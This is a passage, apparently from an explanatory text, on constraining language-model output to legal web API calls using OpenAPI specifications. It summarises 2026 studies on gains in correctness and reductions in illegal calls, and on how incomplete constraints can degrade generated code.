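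In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) applied this to web APIs, which a program uses by sending a request to an address. Many web APIs have a specification in a standard format, OpenAPI, that lists every address with its permitted parameters and their types. The researchers wrote a program that turns such a specification into text patterns for legal calls. The patterns limit the type of request, then the address, then the parameter names, then the type of each value. They also prevent the model from finishing a call before it has supplied all required parameters.

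One of Instagram's addresses returns recent posts with a given tag, and its parameter for the number of posts is `count`. Suppose the model has written

```javascript
axios.get('/tags/cats/media/recent', { params: { 
```

and gives `limit` a probability of 0.6, `count` 0.3 and `max_tag_id` 0.1, with each name as a single token. The specification has no `limit`, so its probability becomes zero. The other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the model writes `count`.

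Maninger and colleagues tested 24 open models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models had to write either the whole API call or, given the address, only its arguments. The table gives averages in percent.

| Task | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Illegal, unconstrained | Illegal, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole call | 13 | 28 | 31 | 0 |
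| Arguments only | 26 | 57 | 39 | 0 |

In the first row, "illegal" means a nonexistent address, and in the second, a nonexistent parameter. The averages leave out models that produced no working code, so the columns don't cover exactly the same models. Still, constraints improved the results of every model that could use them. On 28 tasks from real projects, constraints helped on average but made 6 of 23 models worse at writing whole calls.

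Retrieving the relevant part of the specification also reduced illegal calls, but it led models to add unrequested parameters. Many included Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option, apparently because it appeared in every retrieved entry. Combining retrieval with constraints gave the highest individual scores, including 67% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B on whole calls.

With constraints alone, 72% of the whole calls were still wrong, even though none used an illegal address or parameter. A model can choose a real address for a different operation, or write `count: 50` when the user wanted five posts. If it passes a variable, the constraints can't check what the variable contains. They also apply only within the call, so they can't supply a missing step before it. With the constraints, the share of whole calls that ran fell from 92% to 81%. The prototype also slowed generation from about 30 tokens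 per second to between 7 and 10, though better software could avoid most of the delay.

Constraints can do more harm when they cover a whole programming language. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) tested six models on two benchmarks and found that existing constraint methods produced fewer correct programs than ordinary generation. In TypeScript, a function can call another one defined later in the file. A constraint system that didn't allow for this rejected a valid call and forced the model to continue with text to which it had assigned a very low probability, after which the output became incoherent. Incomplete constraints, which reject some valid code, reduced the number of correct programs by up to 97%, while complete ones increased it by up to 54%.

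Web APIs are a favourable case because an OpenAPI specification is supposed to list everything a request may contain. Python function signatures are often less complete, since they don't have to state types and some accept arbitrary extra parameters. A program that builds constraints from them would have to let some wrong calls through or risk blocking correct ones.
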